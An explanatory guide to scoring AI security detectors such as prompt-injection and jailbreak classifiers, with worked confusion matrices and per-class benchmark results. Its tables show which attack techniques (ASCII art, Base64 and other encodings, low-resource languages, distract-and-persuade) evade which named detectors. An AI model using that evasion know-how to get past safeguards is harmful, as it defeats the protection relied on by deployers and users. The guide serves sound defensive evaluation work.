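# Scorecards for AI security systems: reporting recall, false-positive rates and other per-class results together

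## What a scorecard reports and the numbers it is made of

An AI security system is a detector that flags attacks on an AI product, or misuse of it. It takes text, a screenshot or a record of a model's actions and returns a verdict, usually based on a score. Prompt-injection detectors look for instructions that an attacker has planted in material a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to steer the model away from the user's request. Jailbreak classifiers check users' messages for tricks meant to make a model break its safety rules, and misuse classifiers look for requests that are harmful in themselves. If the product is an agent, meaning a model that browses, runs programs or sends messages on someone's behalf, a filter may also screen what its tools return before the model reads it.

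Names for these systems vary. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses "guardrail model" for a classifier that decides whether content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. The benchmarking firm produced that comparison with NVIDIA, whose own classifiers are among the models in it. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, prefer "supervision system" and include general-purpose language models simply prompted to act as judges.

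A scorecard is a short summary of test results that someone uses to decide whether to deploy, buy or approve such a detector. The simplest scorecard is one sentence with two percentages.

### Who reads a scorecard

The deployer is the team that runs the AI product. It decides whether to switch the detector on, where in the system to put it, and what happens to an input that the detector flags. A miss lets an attack through and a false alarm interrupts a customer, so the team needs both error rates, preferably for traffic like its own. Speed and price matter too. Waibl and colleagues point out that a detector that catches 95% of attacks but costs a dollar and adds three seconds per call is a different choice from one that catches 90% for a tenth of a cent and a tenth of a second, even though the two would be next to each other in an accuracy ranking.

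A buyer choosing among several products may have little to go on beyond the vendors' own figures. According to Waibl and colleagues, one of the few earlier comparisons to report speed came from a guardrail vendor whose own products ranked first in most categories. Artificial Analysis advises buyers to work out which type of error is worse for their product. A consumer chat service can tolerate a few misses but loses users when it blocks innocent messages, while a single miss may be unacceptable in a clinical tool or a child-safety system.

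Inside AI companies, a scorecard's reader is often a safety reviewer, who judges whether a model can be released with its current safeguards. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards on a dangerous model sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership then decides. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it considered the safeguards on its Astra model, including safety classifiers, sufficient for release. It also warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

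A regulator asks whether safeguards cover each danger that the rules name. The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models list systemic risks that safeguards should reduce, including help with chemical or biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. Waibl and colleagues based their 11 categories of harmful content on the parts of that list that a content filter can address, so that a company could use the results to demonstrate coverage. One overall detection rate could not demonstrate this, because it combines the results for all the dangers.

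### The four counts and the metrics

Detector A is an invented example. Its developer tested it on 1,500 attacks and 5,000 harmless inputs and sums up the result as "92% recall at a 2% false-positive rate". Every input in the test is either an attack or harmless, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass. Crossing these two facts gives four counts, which a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix sets out:

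| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | 1,380 true positives (TP) | 120 false negatives (FN) | 1,500 |
| **Harmless inputs** | 100 false positives (FP) | 4,900 true negatives (TN) | 5,000 |

A false negative is a miss and a false positive is a false alarm. Five of the six usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

| Metric | Formula | In plain words | Detector A |
|---|---|---|---|
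| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | The share of attacks that the detector flags | 1,380 / 1,500 = 92.0% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | The share of harmless inputs that the detector flags | 100 / 5,000 = 2.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | The share of flagged inputs that are really attacks | 1,380 / 1,480 = 93.2% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | The harmonic mean of precision and recall, high only if both are high | 2,760 / 2,980 = 92.6% |
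| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | The share of all inputs that the detector sorts correctly | 6,280 / 6,500 = 96.6% |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | (pairs in which the attack scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all attack–harmless pairs | The chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless input | Needs the scores |

Recall is also called the detection rate or true-positive rate. Some evaluations report specificity, the share of harmless inputs that the detector lets pass, instead of the false-positive rate (FPR). Specificity is 100% minus the FPR, so detector A's is 98%.

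Most detectors give each input a score and flag inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC is the area under this curve and equals the pairwise chance in the table. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. The four counts describe a single threshold, so they aren't enough to compute detector A's AUC.

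*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) provides a small example of the same arithmetic on real data. It tested a prompt-injection detector on 50 business documents, 30 of which contained an injection. The detector flagged 22 of those 30 and 2 of the 20 clean documents, which gives 22 true positives, 8 false negatives, 2 false positives and 18 true negatives. Recall is therefore 22/30 (0.733), the false-positive rate is 2/20 (0.100), precision is 22/24 (0.917), and F1 is 0.815. Because the paper reports the counts, readers can check these figures and see how few documents they are based on.

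### Why no single metric is enough

Recall is easy to raise if false alarms do not matter, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. In Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the commercial detector Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Those prompts were a hard test because many wrapped an innocent request in jailbreak wording. On prompt injection, the same product caught 95.6% of attacks and flagged 14.4% of harmless inputs. A buyer who saw only the two detection rates would think the product performed equally well on both tasks.

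A detector can just as easily get a low false-positive rate by flagging almost nothing. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models and their own detector on 9,175 web pages that carried injections and a clean copy of each page. When the models read the pages as HTML, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 1.41% of the clean copies, fewer than any other prompted model. But its accuracy was 54.75%, when random guessing would score 50%, and the two figures together imply that it caught about one attack in nine.

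A count of blocked activity cannot replace recall or the false-positive rate either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports as a headline result that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models, and adds that they can create friction for benign users. A tenfold rise in blocking could come from higher recall, more false alarms, or both. To tell which, a reader needs to know how much of the activity was harmful and how much of the harmful activity still got through.

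Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, which is what an analyst needs to know when an alert comes in. It depends on what share of the inputs are attacks. Attacks make up 23% of detector A's test set. Where they are rarer, as in most real traffic, its precision will be lower than 93.2% even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

Accuracy has a related defect, since a detector that never flags anything can still score well when most inputs are harmless. It would score 76.9% on detector A's test, where 5,000 of the 6,500 inputs are harmless. On ToxicChat, one of the three datasets that Artificial Analysis used, it would score roughly 93%, because only about 7% of the prompts are toxic.

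F1 does penalise a detector that flags almost nothing, which helps explain its popularity as a headline figure, but it doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. On HTML pages, Chen and colleagues measured similar F1 scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro (88.85 out of 100) and Claude Opus 5.5 (86.50). Yet Gemini flagged 22.71% of the clean pages and Opus 4.03%, and the published figures imply that Gemini caught about 98% of the attacks and Opus about 80%. Gemini would interrupt a browsing agent on more than a fifth of ordinary pages, while Opus would let through about one injection in five. Artificial Analysis, which also leads with F1, notes that the measure "does not show where the errors come from" and publishes recall and specificity next to it.

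AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that no one would use. OpenAI's documentation for a prompt-injection check lists results for several of its models. With the smallest, gpt-4.1-nano, the check has an AUC of 0.9431, but its recall is 0.000 at a threshold that holds the false-positive rate to 1%. With the next model up, gpt-4.1-mini, the AUC is 0.9930 and recall at the same false-positive rate is 0.986. The AUCs differ by only about 0.05, yet at that false-positive rate the check catches almost all injections with one model and none with the other. A team that can tolerate a 1% false-positive rate therefore needs the recall at that rate, which can't be read from the AUC.

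For most decisions, it therefore makes sense to build a scorecard around recall and the false-positive rate, reported side by side and measured at the same threshold. Detector A's headline already has this form.

### What detector A's headline leaves out

The headline is also correct. The problem is visible only when the developer splits the test by class. An attack class is a named kind of attack or misuse with its own test examples and recall. A benign class is a named kind of harmless input with its own test examples and false-positive rate. Detector A's test had four attack classes and three benign ones.

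| Class | Test examples | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack classes** | | | **Recall** |
| Direct injection (typed straight into the prompt) | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |
| Indirect injection in tool outputs | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Encoded text (an attack disguised in a code such as Base64) | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Data exfiltration (attempts to extract private data) | 250 | 240 | 96% |
| *All attacks* | *1,500* | *1,380* | *92%* |
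| **Benign classes** | | | **False-positive rate** |
| Ordinary chat | 4,000 | 8 | 0.2% |
| Tool outputs | 800 | 48 | 6% |
| Security-related questions | 200 | 44 | 22% |
| *All harmless inputs* | *5,000* | *100* | *2%* |

Detector A misses 30 of the 50 encoded attacks and flags more than a fifth of the harmless questions about security. The headline figures hide both failures because they pool all examples and both classes are small. Two thirds of the attacks are direct injections. Overall recall would have been 90.7% if the detector had missed every encoded attack and 94% if it had caught them all, a difference of just over three points. Ordinary chat makes up 80% of the harmless inputs but causes only 8 of the 100 false alarms, while security questions make up 4% and cause 44.

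How much this matters depends on the reader. An attacker can choose the class, and one who learns about the weakness will encode every attack. A company putting detector A in front of an assistant for its security staff should expect roughly the 22% figure. A team building an agent that mostly reads tool outputs should look at the 75% recall and 6% false-positive rate, which are much worse than the headline results.

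Published results show gaps as wide as these. The detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* had an overall recall of 0.733. It caught all six attacks in each of three families, three of six in a fourth, and one of six attempts to extract the system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model). Six examples per family is very few, but the paper plausibly attributes the misses to injected sentences that kept the polite business tone of the documents around them. Waibl and colleagues tested 19 systems on harmful requests drawn as ASCII art, which forms letters out of keyboard characters, and 17 detected fewer than half of the requests.

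An attack class that is missing from the test cannot lower the headline numbers. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) reports a recall of 0.994 at a false-positive rate of 0.026 for a small detector built for systems that fetch documents to help a model answer. The test examples came from the same generating process as the training examples. On an outside benchmark whose attackers plant fluent false statements instead of instructions, recall fell to nearly zero. Rai reports this in full and treats such attacks as outside the detector's purpose, which is fair, but readers could not learn of that limit from the two headline numbers.

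Some detectors perform evenly across attack classes. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) measured a fine-tuned language model, DeBERTa-v3, on six subtypes of injection and found recall between 0.958 and 1.000, with 0.999 on encoded attacks and a false-positive rate of 0.013. So not all detectors do as poorly on encoded text as detector A, which scored 40%. But an even detector and an uneven one can have the same headline figure, so readers need the per-class results to tell them apart.

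### From test records to a finished page

A scorecard starts from a file of test records, with one row per input giving the input's class, its true label, the detector's score and what the detector did. Before collecting these records, the team chooses the attack classes and benign classes that its readers' decisions depend on. It also writes down a decision convention, the rule for which outcomes count as "flagged" when the detector can also send an input to a human for review. The team then fixes the threshold, runs the test, counts the outcomes in each class, and reports each rate with its count and uncertainty. Only then does it compute summary figures, which it reports beside a floor, the minimum result that every class must reach whatever the average. It checks that the test inputs are sound and resemble the traffic the detector will meet, removes any figure likely to mislead, and gives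 the scorecard to a reviewer who has reason to doubt it.

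## Choosing the attack classes and benign classes

Choosing classes starts with a threat model, a short account of who might attack the product, which text they can write, and what they want. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) sets one out for detectors that screen what an agent's tools return. The attacker controls part of the returned text, such as a calendar entry, a product review or a table cell, but cannot change the user's request, the agent or the detector. The attacker may want the agent to do something consequential (send money, forward a file), perform an unrelated task, or answer the user's question differently. These three goals, all pursued through one channel, are nearly a list of attack classes. A public chat service needs a different list, because its users are the likely attackers and they want the model to write something harmful.

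### Ways to divide attacks

Rows can follow the channel an attack arrives by, the technique that disguises it, the harm it would do, or its language.

A detector may handle the same subject differently depending on the channel in which it appears. Waibl and colleagues tested harmful user requests and model responses to those requests separately. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a judge, flagged 38.2% of the self-harm requests and 89.0% of the self-harm responses. A team that screens only what users type would greatly overestimate the judge's recall on self-harm if it relied on the figure for responses.

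A jailbreak's technique is the way it disguises a request. Waibl and colleagues sorted jailbreaks into 13 techniques, from ASCII art to role-play. They left out prompts that an optimising program tailors to one target model, because a detector has to work in front of any model.

Attack classes can be defined by harm, meaning what the attacker would get. Across the 24 systems that Waibl and colleagues ran on plain harmful requests, mean detection ranged from 65.7% for cheating, plagiarism and spam to 90.6% for harm to minors. One of those systems, GPT-5.2, caught 89.5% of all the harmful requests but only 64.4% of the hate speech. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guard models on eight categories of harm in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, and mean recall ranged from 43% for threats to 78% for suicide and self-harm. EthicalEye, which ranked eighth overall, had the best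 recall on harassment (89.5%) and profanity (92.3%) but caught only 41.6% of the self-harm content. It might be a reasonable choice for a gaming forum, but it would be a poor one for a counselling service.

Prompt injections can be classed by the attacker's goal, as misuse is classed by harm. Liu compared detectors by goal on BIPIA, a public collection of injections planted in emails, tables and code, with each detector's threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. The detector Sheltron caught 87% of injections that change how the model answers the user's question, but only 16% of active code attacks. A general-purpose Qwen model acting as a judge caught 1% of the first kind and 61% of the second. Liu notes that the judge was instructed to check only for actions, which may explain part of the gap between its two results.

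Language is easy to forget because most test sets are in English. Waibl and colleagues gave a separate row to attacks in languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-5.2 caught 88.8% of those attacks, while the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, caught 0.9%. Waibl and colleagues left out widely spoken languages, where models have had plenty of safety training, to concentrate on hard cases. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a company with many customers writing in Hindi or French still needs rows for both attacks and harmless inputs in those languages.

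### What makes a class usable

Few teams have the resources to report a scorecard row for every combination of channel, technique, harm and language. A class is worth a row if it has a written definition, enough examples, no overlap with other rows, and a distinct consequence when the detector misses it.

Small differences in how a class is defined can greatly change a result. Two of Waibl and colleagues' techniques hide a harmful question among innocent questions and answers. "Few-shot hacking" puts it at the end, and "distract and persuade" puts it earlier. Mistral Large 3 caught 88.2% of the few-shot hacking attacks and 32.4% of the distract and persuade attacks. If both had been defined only as "a harmful question among harmless ones", two testers could have built different test sets and reported very different recall for the same model.

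It is harder to decide whether a planted instruction counts as an attack when the instruction itself is harmless. Many BIPIA injections only ask the model to recommend a book or translate its reply. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) dropped those categories on the grounds that a detector that lets them pass is arguably right. Counting them as attacks had left almost no gap between the scores of attacks and clean documents. Liu kept injections that set the model an unrelated harmless task, and these were the hardest to catch for nearly every detector. PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA inputs, caught 93%, and no other approach caught more than 39%. For an agent, Liu's choice seems better, since an outsider who can set the agent any task has some control over it. But both choices are reasonable, and the scorecard can accommodate them by giving harmless instructions their own row, which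 readers who agree with Biswas can ignore.

Waibl and colleagues gave each harm category 100 examples, which still leaves each rate uncertain by roughly nine percentage points either way. Detector A's rate on encoded attacks is even less certain because it comes from only 50 examples. When examples take a lot of work to produce, it is better to merge classes than to report each one separately. Waibl and colleagues defined five psychological techniques, such as fake authority and nested fictional scenes, but a language model had to write a scenario for every prompt. They therefore pooled the five into one row, so their 13 techniques produce nine rows of results.

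Detector A's four attack classes overlap because they mix channel (direct, indirect), technique (encoded text) and goal (data exfiltration). A Base64-encoded instruction on a web page that tells an agent to email out a customer list would fit three of them. If the developer counted it three times, the class counts would no longer add up to 1,500, and one miss would lower three rates.

One remedy is to rank the classes and count each example only under the first that fits. Anything encoded goes under encoded text, any remaining attempt to extract private data goes under exfiltration, and the rest is divided by channel. The totals then add up, but exfiltration attempts that arrive through tool outputs are counted under exfiltration, so the 75% recall for indirect injection does not cover them. The cleaner remedy is to label every example once on each basis and print a short table for each basis,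 all with the same total. Waibl and colleagues' jailbreaks can be labeled this way because each started as a request with a harm label and was then disguised.

Finally, a miss in one class should matter differently from a miss in another. Biswas tested a sample of 13 injections from each category against a small open model with no other defence. Injections telling the model to answer in emoji worked all 13 times, those planting a scam worked 8 times, and those asking for reversed text worked once. A scam link in an answer does more damage than emoji, so the class that works most often isn't necessarily the most serious. If two classes would do the same damage and call for the same fix, they can usually share a row.

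### Which error rate belongs to which class

Readers often ask for the false-positive rate "for" encoded attacks, or for some other attack class. A detector that answers only yes or no has no such rate. When it flags a harmless input, its bare "yes" does not reveal which attack it suspected. There is no way to divide detector A's 100 false alarms among its four attack classes. Attack rows therefore have a recall and no false-positive rate, and benign rows have a false-positive rate and no recall, as in these four rows from detector A's results:

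| Class | Test examples | Flagged | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: indirect injection in tool outputs | 200 | 150 | 75% | – |
| Attack: encoded text | 50 | 20 | 40% | – |
| Harmless: tool outputs | 800 | 48 | – | 6% |
| Harmless: security-related questions | 200 | 44 | – | 22% |

Filling the blank cells in the attack rows with the overall 2% would wrongly suggest that someone had measured that figure separately for each attack.

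Some detectors also name the category they suspect. Each category then has a one-against-the-rest false-positive rate: of all the inputs that do not belong to the category, the share to which the detector wrongly gives its name. Suppose that detector A named a class every time it flagged something, with the same 1,380 attacks and 100 harmless inputs flagged as before. Its results might look like this:

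| Category | Correctly named | Recall for the name | Other inputs wrongly given the name | One-against-the-rest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 930 of 1,000 | 93% | 90 of 5,500 | 1.6% |
| Indirect injection | 110 of 200 | 55% | 60 of 6,300 | 1.0% |
| Encoded text | 15 of 50 | 30% | 5 of 6,450 | 0.08% |
| Data exfiltration | 210 of 250 | 84% | 60 of 6,250 | 1.0% |

Recall is lower here because the detector flagged 115 attacks under the wrong name. Each of these counts as a miss for its true category and as a false positive for another, even though the detector flagged it. The 215 wrong names in the table are those 115 attacks plus the 100 harmless inputs. If the product blocks everything the detector flags, the name doesn't matter and the first layout is the right one. The second is useful when the product's response depends on the name, for example if it sends self-harm messages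 to a support team and bans users for fraud attempts.

One-against-the-rest false-positive rates also tend to make a detector look good. The rate for encoded text is 0.08% largely because almost everything in the test belongs to another class and the detector seldom applies that label. These rates count mislabelled attacks together with interruptions to legitimate customers, so a scorecard in the second layout still needs its benign rows.

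A team can measure false alarms on harmless inputs that resemble a particular attack by building a matching benign class. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *POLY-GUARD* by rewriting unsafe examples so that they kept the topic but complied with the rule. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into the same disguises as harmful ones. The scorecard should label the resulting false-positive rate with the name of the benign class, such as "harmless requests in ASCII art".

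### How much attack classes differ

Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak test is useful for comparing techniques because it applied each one to the same 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, leaving out only some translations that failed a quality check. The table gives the medians for 19 systems. Each row covers nearly the same requests, so differences between rows come from the technique and not from the subject.

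| Technique | Median detection of harmful requests | Median FPR on harmless requests in the same disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Structural obfuscation (request buried in JSON, XML or Markdown) | 96.0% | 46.0% |
| Adversarial suffix (nonsense string at the end) | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| TokenBreak (stray characters inside sensitive words) | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| Few-shot hacking | 88.2% | 1.0% |
| Five psychological techniques, pooled | 85.3% | 20.0% |
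| Distract and persuade | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| Encoding (Base64, ROT13, leetspeak) | 77.7% | 2.3% |
| Low-resource language | 73.9% | 0.0% |
| ASCII art | 11.6% | 1.0% |

Detection rates are far lower for ASCII art than for the other attack classes. The two systems that caught more than half of the ASCII-art attacks seem to have reacted to the look of the text rather than to the harmful requests. LLM Guard flagged every ASCII-art prompt, harmful or not, and PIGuard flagged 90% of the harmful ones and 88% of the harmless ones.

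The same suspicion applies to structural obfuscation, which has the highest detection rate in the table, at 96%. The typical system also flagged almost half of the harmless requests obfuscated in the same way, so some of that 96% probably comes from flagging odd formatting. A reader who saw only the detection column would conclude that detectors handle this technique best.

Medians hide differences between products. GPT-5.2 caught 93.9% of harmful encoded requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97.9% but flagged 81% of the harmless ones. GPT-5 mini caught 29% of the harmful requests.

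Biswas found a similar spread within a single detector. He set the threshold of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested it on 30 injections from each of seven BIPIA categories. The miss rate was 10% for misinformation, 33% for scams, 53% for emoji substitution, 63% for reversed text, 73% for both Base64 and substitution ciphers, and 83% for translation. With only 30 examples per class, chance could easily explain the order of neighbouring categories, but not the gap between 3 misses for misinformation and 25 for translation.

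In a follow-up experiment, Biswas tested the effect of an instruction's wording separately from the effect of placing it inside a document. Prompt Guard 2's scores rose when the instruction sounded harmful and barely changed when it was moved into a document. This would explain why the detector did best on scams and misinformation, the two categories with harmful content, and worse on the five that only change how the model answers. The pooled miss rate for all seven categories, 56%, doesn't show this pattern.

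### How much kinds of harmless text differ

False-positive rates vary at least as much. To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in two simulated environments for agents, with no attacker and no language model involved. AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and chat, supplied 339 outputs, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline, supplied 1,533. Liu also collected about 7,500 passages from web pages, business emails and README files that describe software projects.

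At its default threshold, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of the web pages, 1.2% of the emails, 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of the τ-bench outputs. A product that stops a task whenever the detector flags something would have stopped 69% of the AgentDojo tasks and 80% of the τ-bench tasks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. One that PIGuard, another detector, flagged with full confidence was a message confirming a password change.

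Some detectors have the reverse problem, as a selection of Liu's 15 shows:

| Detector | FPR on web, email and README text | FPR on AgentDojo outputs | FPR on τ-bench outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Testing only on prose would lead a buyer to reject Qualifire Sentinel, which almost never interrupts an agent, and accept ProtectAI v2, which interrupts agents constantly. Detectors that over-flagged one set of tool outputs tended to over-flag the other, while their recall was much less consistent. But a detector's false-positive rates on the two sets could still differ widely, as Prismor's did, so a scorecard may need more than one row for tool outputs if an agent uses very different tools.

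Format accounts for part of this. AgentDojo returns its data as YAML, a plain-text format in which a label precedes each value. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate on one set of AgentDojo outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its recall at the default threshold hardly changed. The definition of a benign class should therefore state both the topic of the text and the format in which the detector receives it.

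A false-positive rate can depend heavily on the choice of harmless text, as two published evaluations of Qwen Guard show. Harsh and colleagues' figures imply that the 4-billion-parameter version flagged 46% of their harmless examples. Waibl and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version on 300 plainly innocent requests, and these flagged 0.7% and 0.0%. Harsh and colleagues took all their harmless examples from one collection of text snippets and treated a snippet as harmless if its automated toxicity score was no higher than 0.5. By their figures, about four fifths of those snippets scored above 0.3, so many were probably borderline. They acknowledge that using a single source may bias their results. Each evaluation had only one benign class, so its percentages are false-positive rates for that class and not for harmless text in general.

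### Ordinary and deliberately hard harmless inputs

Benign classes should include both ordinary traffic and inputs chosen because they resemble attacks. Ordinary traffic gives an estimate of how many false alarms the product will produce from day to day. The hard examples show whether the detector reacts to suspicious words or formats instead of to attacks, and which customers will get false alarms as a result. If detector A's scorecard had only the row for ordinary chat, a security company wouldn't learn about the false alarms on security questions until its own staff ran into them. A general chat service that saw only the row for security questions would reject the detector, even though it rarely flags ordinary chat by mistake.

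NotInject is a common hard set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections, such as "ignore". Biswas found that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19.2% of NotInject at the threshold where it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides the set by the number of trigger words. IBM's Granite model flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word (2 prompts) and 10.62% of those with three (12 prompts). The paper's own detector flagged none. Dividing the set this way takes little work and gives better evidence than a single average that a detector is reacting to the trigger words.

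Different kinds of hard examples test different weaknesses. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that combine text and images. The paper tests it on three hard classes made from 218 harmless prompts: mismatched image and text, alarming vocabulary, and role-play. The detector did worst on alarming vocabulary, flagging 40 of 218 prompts (18.35%). The paper also reports an average over the three classes, but a team whose users write about medicine or crime needs the separate result for alarming vocabulary.

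A set designed to be hard may not be hard for a particular detector. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that, in its tests, Llama Guard flagged 11 of 805 ordinary prompts (1.37%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts (2.20%) from OR-Bench, a set built to provoke needless refusals. This difference is small compared with those above. It could mean that Llama Guard handles such prompts well, or that these prompts don't test its weak points.

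A scorecard should also have separate rows for self-written and outside hard examples. *PIDS-Bench* retrained two detectors with 419 extra harmless prompts full of security language. False alarms nearly disappeared on its own curated hard prompts, which followed templates, but largely remained on 872 hard prompts from outside sources, which were closer to real traffic. Adding more of the curated examples did not help with the outside prompts. Pooling the two sets would have made the retraining look more successful than it was.

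### How finely to divide

Published taxonomies range from a handful of classes to hundreds. Harsh and colleagues use eight. Waibl and colleagues chose 11 kinds of harm after rejecting some existing lists as too detailed, with more than 50 categories, and others as incomplete or unbalanced. Some of the rejected lists had several entries for cyberattacks but grouped assault, drug offences and harassment together. Kang and colleagues extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and education. They argue that a label such as "privacy violation" can mean different things in different settings, such as social media and a personnel department.

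Narrow classes make failures easier to find and fix. On the categories that Kang and colleagues drew from Instagram's rules, the average F1 of 19 guard models was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Narrow classes also reveal losses between versions that an average can hide. Average F1 over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 for the first version of Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth, but the fourth version scored 0.734 on hate speech, below the third version's 0.777. A platform worried mainly about hate speech would have reason to hesitate before upgrading from the third version.

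A broad attack class can hide an almost total failure on one technique. Waibl and colleagues group six techniques, including ASCII art, under "language and symbol obfuscation". GPT-5.2 would score about 80% on that group overall, even though it caught only 11.6% of the ASCII art attacks and at least 88% of the attacks using each of the other five techniques.

But a long list leaves fewer examples for each class, and more classes will look bad by chance. Suppose a detector truly catches 90% of attacks in each of 20 classes, and the team tests 30 examples per class. On average, one or two classes will show a recall of 80% or less by chance. The team might then spend weeks trying to fix a weakness that doesn't exist. A list of four hundred rows is also too long for buyers to read.

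A sensible compromise is to keep detailed labels in the test records but group them into perhaps five to fifteen attack classes on the scorecard. Part of a class gets its own row if it has enough examples and either behaves very differently from the rest or would do a different kind of damage. By that rule, ASCII art gets its own row, while Base64 and ROT13 can share one until the results give a reason to separate them. The team should write down the main list of classes before it runs the test. If it chooses the groups after seeing the results, it can hide poor results on one class by merging it with a stronger one, and readers of the scorecard couldn't tell.

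## Deciding what counts as a detection and as a false alarm

Once the team has chosen its classes, it needs rules for counting each test record. "970 of 1,000 flagged" is clear only if the detector returned a yes or no for every input. Many detectors have a third outcome, such as sending the input to a person. Sometimes the detector returns no result because it timed out or its provider rejected the request. An agent may also read dozens of inputs during one task, and any of them can trigger a false alarm that stops the task.

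### Outcomes between allow and block

CASCADE is a prompt-injection detector for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. It marks each request as allow, review or block. Its developers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, audited their own test of it by going back to the individual records of 5,000 requests (*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, 2026). They had run two versions of the detector, the second of which adds a small language model that rereads some of the requests headed for review.

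| Outcome | Basic version: attacks | Basic version: harmless | With added model: attacks | With added model: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 182 | 1,343 | 182 | 1,343 |
| Sent to review | 3,269 | 155 | 1,826 | 106 |
| Blocked | 28 | 23 | 1,471 | 72 |
| *Total* | *3,479* | *1,521* | *3,479* | *1,521* |

To compute recall and a false-positive rate from this table, the team needs to decide which outcomes count as flagged. If both review and block count, the basic version has a recall of 94.77% (3,297 of 3,479 attacks) and a false-positive rate of 11.70% (178 of 1,521 harmless requests). If only block counts, the same run has a recall of 0.80% (28 attacks) and a false-positive rate of 1.51% (23 harmless requests).

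Both pairs of figures are correct, but a seller could mislead buyers by combining the recall from the first pair with the false-positive rate from the second. Even a correctly matched pair doesn't show how many requests were sent to a human rather than blocked. The basic version sent 68.5% of all requests to a human and blocked only 1%, and most companies could not staff a review queue of that size.

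The convention also affects comparisons with other detectors. The audit included a simple rule engine that has no review outcome and blocks whatever it flags. Its false-positive rate was 6.05%, about half of CASCADE's 11.70%. But the rule engine blocked 92 harmless requests, while the basic version of CASCADE blocked 23, all 23 because of a component meant for checking outputs. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid turning customers away would therefore rank the two detectors differently under the two conventions.

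### Two detectors with one confusion matrix

The added language model moved 1,492 requests from review to block, of which 1,443 were attacks and 49 were harmless. The first convention counts both reviewed and blocked requests as flagged, so the two versions have the same confusion matrix: 3,297 true positives, 182 false negatives, 178 false positives and 1,343 true negatives. The added model took about 2.5 seconds on each of the 1,628 requests it read, and a buyer comparing the matrices would conclude that it had no benefit.

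Only a move from review to allow could have changed the matrix. The added model classified 90 requests as harmless, 57 of them correctly, but CASCADE's rules kept all 90 in review. Releasing them would have resulted in 57 fewer false positives and 33 more missed attacks.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend printing the distribution of outcomes next to the confusion matrix, together with the referral rate (the share of all traffic sent to a human for review) and the precision of blocks. The developer already has the data for all of these. With them, the difference between the two versions is obvious:

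| | Basic version | With added model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and FPR, review and block both flagged | 94.77% and 11.70% | 94.77% and 11.70% |
| Recall and FPR, only blocks flagged | 0.80% and 1.51% | 42.28% and 4.73% |
| Referral rate | 68.5% | 38.6% |
| Precision of blocks | 54.90% | 95.33% |

The added model cut the review queue by almost half and made blocks far more likely to be correct, but it tripled the number of harmless requests blocked without a human check. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what reviewers cost and how much harm a wrong block does, which the audit did not measure.

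A referral rate from a test can't be used directly to plan staffing, because it depends on how common attacks are. Attacks made up 70% of CASCADE's test, in which the basic version referred 94.0% of the attacks and 10.2% of the harmless requests. If attacks were 1% of real traffic, it would refer about 11% of requests. At a million requests a day, reviewers would have to read about 110,000, more than nine in ten of them harmless. A scorecard should therefore give separate referral rates for attacks and harmless inputs, so that readers can work out the total for their own traffic.

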